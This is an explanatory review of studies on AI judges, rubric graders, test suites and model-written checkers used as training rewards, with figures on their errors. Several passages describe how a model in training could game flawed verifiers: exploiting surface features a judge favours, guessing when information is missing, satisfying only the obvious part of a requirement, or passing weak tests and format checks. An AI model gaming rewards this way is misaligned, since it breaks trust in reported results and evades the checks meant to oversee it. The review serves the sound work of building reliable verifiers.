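*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) tested how two AI judges graded answers to olympiad math problems. A mathematician cleaned up the 4,428 problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark to produce Omni-MATH-2. The team set aside 247 problems that can't be graded with an answer key, such as requests for a proof, and had five models answer the other 4,181. GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, an older model built for the original benchmark, then graded the answers.

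Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these. In 14 cases, the question or the answer key was flawed. In the rest, Omni-Judge, the older judge, made 81 of the errors (96.4%) and GPT-5 mini made three. Omni-Judge's usual error was failing to recognize that two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected an answer that differed from the key only in how it combined two fractions.

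The sample suggests that Omni-Judge was wrong in roughly 270 of the 338 disagreements, or about 6.5% of all the answers, so the 96.4% isn't its overall error rate. The overall rate would also include any mistakes that both judges made, but nobody reviewed the answers on which they agreed.

These mistakes affected some models more than others. The two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, gave Kimi K2 Thinking almost the same score, but Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 6.5 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter of the problems. If a judge rejects one model's right answers more often than another's, some feature of how the answers look must affect its verdicts, and a model in training could learn to change that feature.

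GPT-5 mini also made mistakes when the answer key was incomplete, because it followed its instructions to trust the key. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, but *m* = 9 and *n* = 2 also work, since 17 divides 85, and there are infinitely many others. GPT-5 found them all, but GPT-5 mini marked its answer wrong.

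Both judges also penalised honest answers to impossible questions. On 28 problems with a missing picture, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A model trained with either judge's verdicts as its reward would learn to guess when information is missing.

### Judging against a rubric

When there is no single right answer, a judge often checks the work against a rubric, which is a list of specific requirements. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 such checks on research reports and records of coding agents' work. Two groups of people labelled each check independently. They agreed on 90.4% and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

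The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements the work met and its accuracy on requirements the work didn't meet. This equals 1 − (*a* + *r*)/2, so the reward gap is 1 less than twice the balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, research reports | 94.7% | 0.89 |
| People, research reports | 94.5% | 0.89 |
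| GPT-5.4, coding agents | 89.4% | 0.79 |
| People, coding agents | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, research reports | 51.6% | 0.03 |

The best judges were about as accurate as people, but Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of mistake, and neither is random. If the mistakes were random, gaps of 0.8 or 0.9 would be plenty for training. In the first kind, partial satisfaction, the judge accepts work that meets only part of a requirement. In the second, requirement expansion, it adds a condition that the rubric doesn't contain, such as specific wording, and rejects work for not meeting it.

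For example, one requirement was that an assistant shouldn't reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to show the user a secret key, but gave the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the reply because of the refusal. A model rewarded this way could learn to do only the most obvious part of a task.

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of the same judge helped for the first three to five votes and then hardly at all. Adding a different judge is more promising. Peng and colleagues report a 16% overlap between the leading judges' errors on research reports, which they call surprisingly low. If 16% is the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, each judge repeated about 28% of the other's errors. Independent judges with the same accuracy would repeat only 7% or 8%, so a second judge helps much less than its own accuracy suggests.

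### More tests, and checks that a model writes

Replacing an AI judge with a program removes some of these problems, but a program can also reward wrong work. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a set of about 105 tests. Zhang ran each version five times and set out the main comparisons in advance.

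The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points. About 48% of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set of tests had real bugs. But on new tasks, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, and the study rules out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points.

These mistakes were systematic, since a wrong program that passed once would always pass. They probably did so little harm because each bug was specific to its task. In the largest group of wrongly rewarded programs, all 55 were different, so there was no single trick that could spread from task to task. The false-acceptance rate also didn't grow during the 400 training steps or when Zhang continued training for twice as long. But Zhang tested only small models, and a stronger model might find a general weakness that the small ones missed.

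Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, where the weak tests would fail. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards each task later produced. A team could use these counts to decide which tests to strengthen first.

Writing better tests is hard. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which a language model tried to repair weak tests for real software projects, and 62% of its new tests rejected the correct solution.

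*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a language model to write and improve the checking programs. The system starts with answers already labeled right or wrong, and the model writes several small sets of Python checks. A critic examines which answers a set wrongly accepts or rejects, and the model revises the checks. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the best set, which had one to six checks in every experiment.

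On a test of calling software functions, this raised the F1 score of GPT-5.4's checks from 30 to 85. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the same labelled answers were used to guide the search and to measure the result. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same checks to another model's answers, the F1 score fell to 50. On competition mathematics, it fell only from 80 to 75.

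Giving the best checks to GPT-4.1 as tools raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 17 points, depending on the task. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest also using the checks as training rewards, but haven't tested this. Doing so could be risky because the most common checks concern format and structure, which a model can get right without solving the problem.

### Sampling answers and updating the verifier

A verifier's accuracy can change during training because the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that worked without an answer key. As the models it checked got stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the worst figures applied together, the verifier would accept 51% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones, a gap of −0.32,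 and training would favour wrong answers. The two figures come from different comparisons, so this only illustrates how a verifier that was good enough at the start could later do harm.

One precaution is to have experts regularly read a new random sample of accepted answers. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of accepted answers, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing no examples of it. If the exploit spreads to 2% of accepted answers, that chance falls below 1%. Small samples can therefore catch an exploit while it is spreading, if they are taken often enough.

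Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o in much this way, on 1,000 questions at each checkpoint, and saw the reward diverge near step 450. People can also check a small sample before training starts. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) did this with several rule-based checkers and ruled out two of them. These examples show that samples can expose a bad verifier, but they don't measure how much accuracy regular sampling by experts would save.

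The evidence for using a stronger verifier is better. In one programming experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the best reward rose from 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier to 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek also retrained its verifier in each round, using meta-verification to discourage invented errors. But the collapse in Huang and colleagues' experiment came from a checker that extra training had made more accurate. A team should therefore try an updated verifier in a short training run before relying on it.

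### What happens to hard examples when teams discard disputes

Discarding every answer on which two checkers disagree removes some bad questions without needing experts. But in Ballon and colleagues' sample, it would have removed 86 answers to apparently sound questions along with the 14 flawed cases. The judges tended to disagree most on the hardest problems, so those problems would lose the most answers.

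The false-rejection rates of 49% and 0.6% show how large this effect could be. The table shows what would happen to correct answers if two checkers both had these rates and made mistakes independently.

| Verdicts on a right answer | Hardest quarter of problems | Easiest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept, so it earns a reward | 26% | 98.8% |
| They disagree, so the team discards it | 50% | 1.2% |
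| Both reject, so it counts as wrong | 24% | Under 0.01% |

On a hard problem, the model might produce one right answer in eight attempts. In this example, that answer would earn a reward only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, if the checkers reject the wrong answers, every remaining answer gets a reward of zero and the model learns nothing. On an easy problem with seven right answers out of eight, losing one makes little difference. Discarding disputed answers therefore shifts training towards problems the model can already solve, even though it learns the most from rare successes on hard ones.

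If a team can afford experts for only some disputes, it should start with problems that the model rarely solves, because one expert verdict can determine whether the model learns anything from such a problem.
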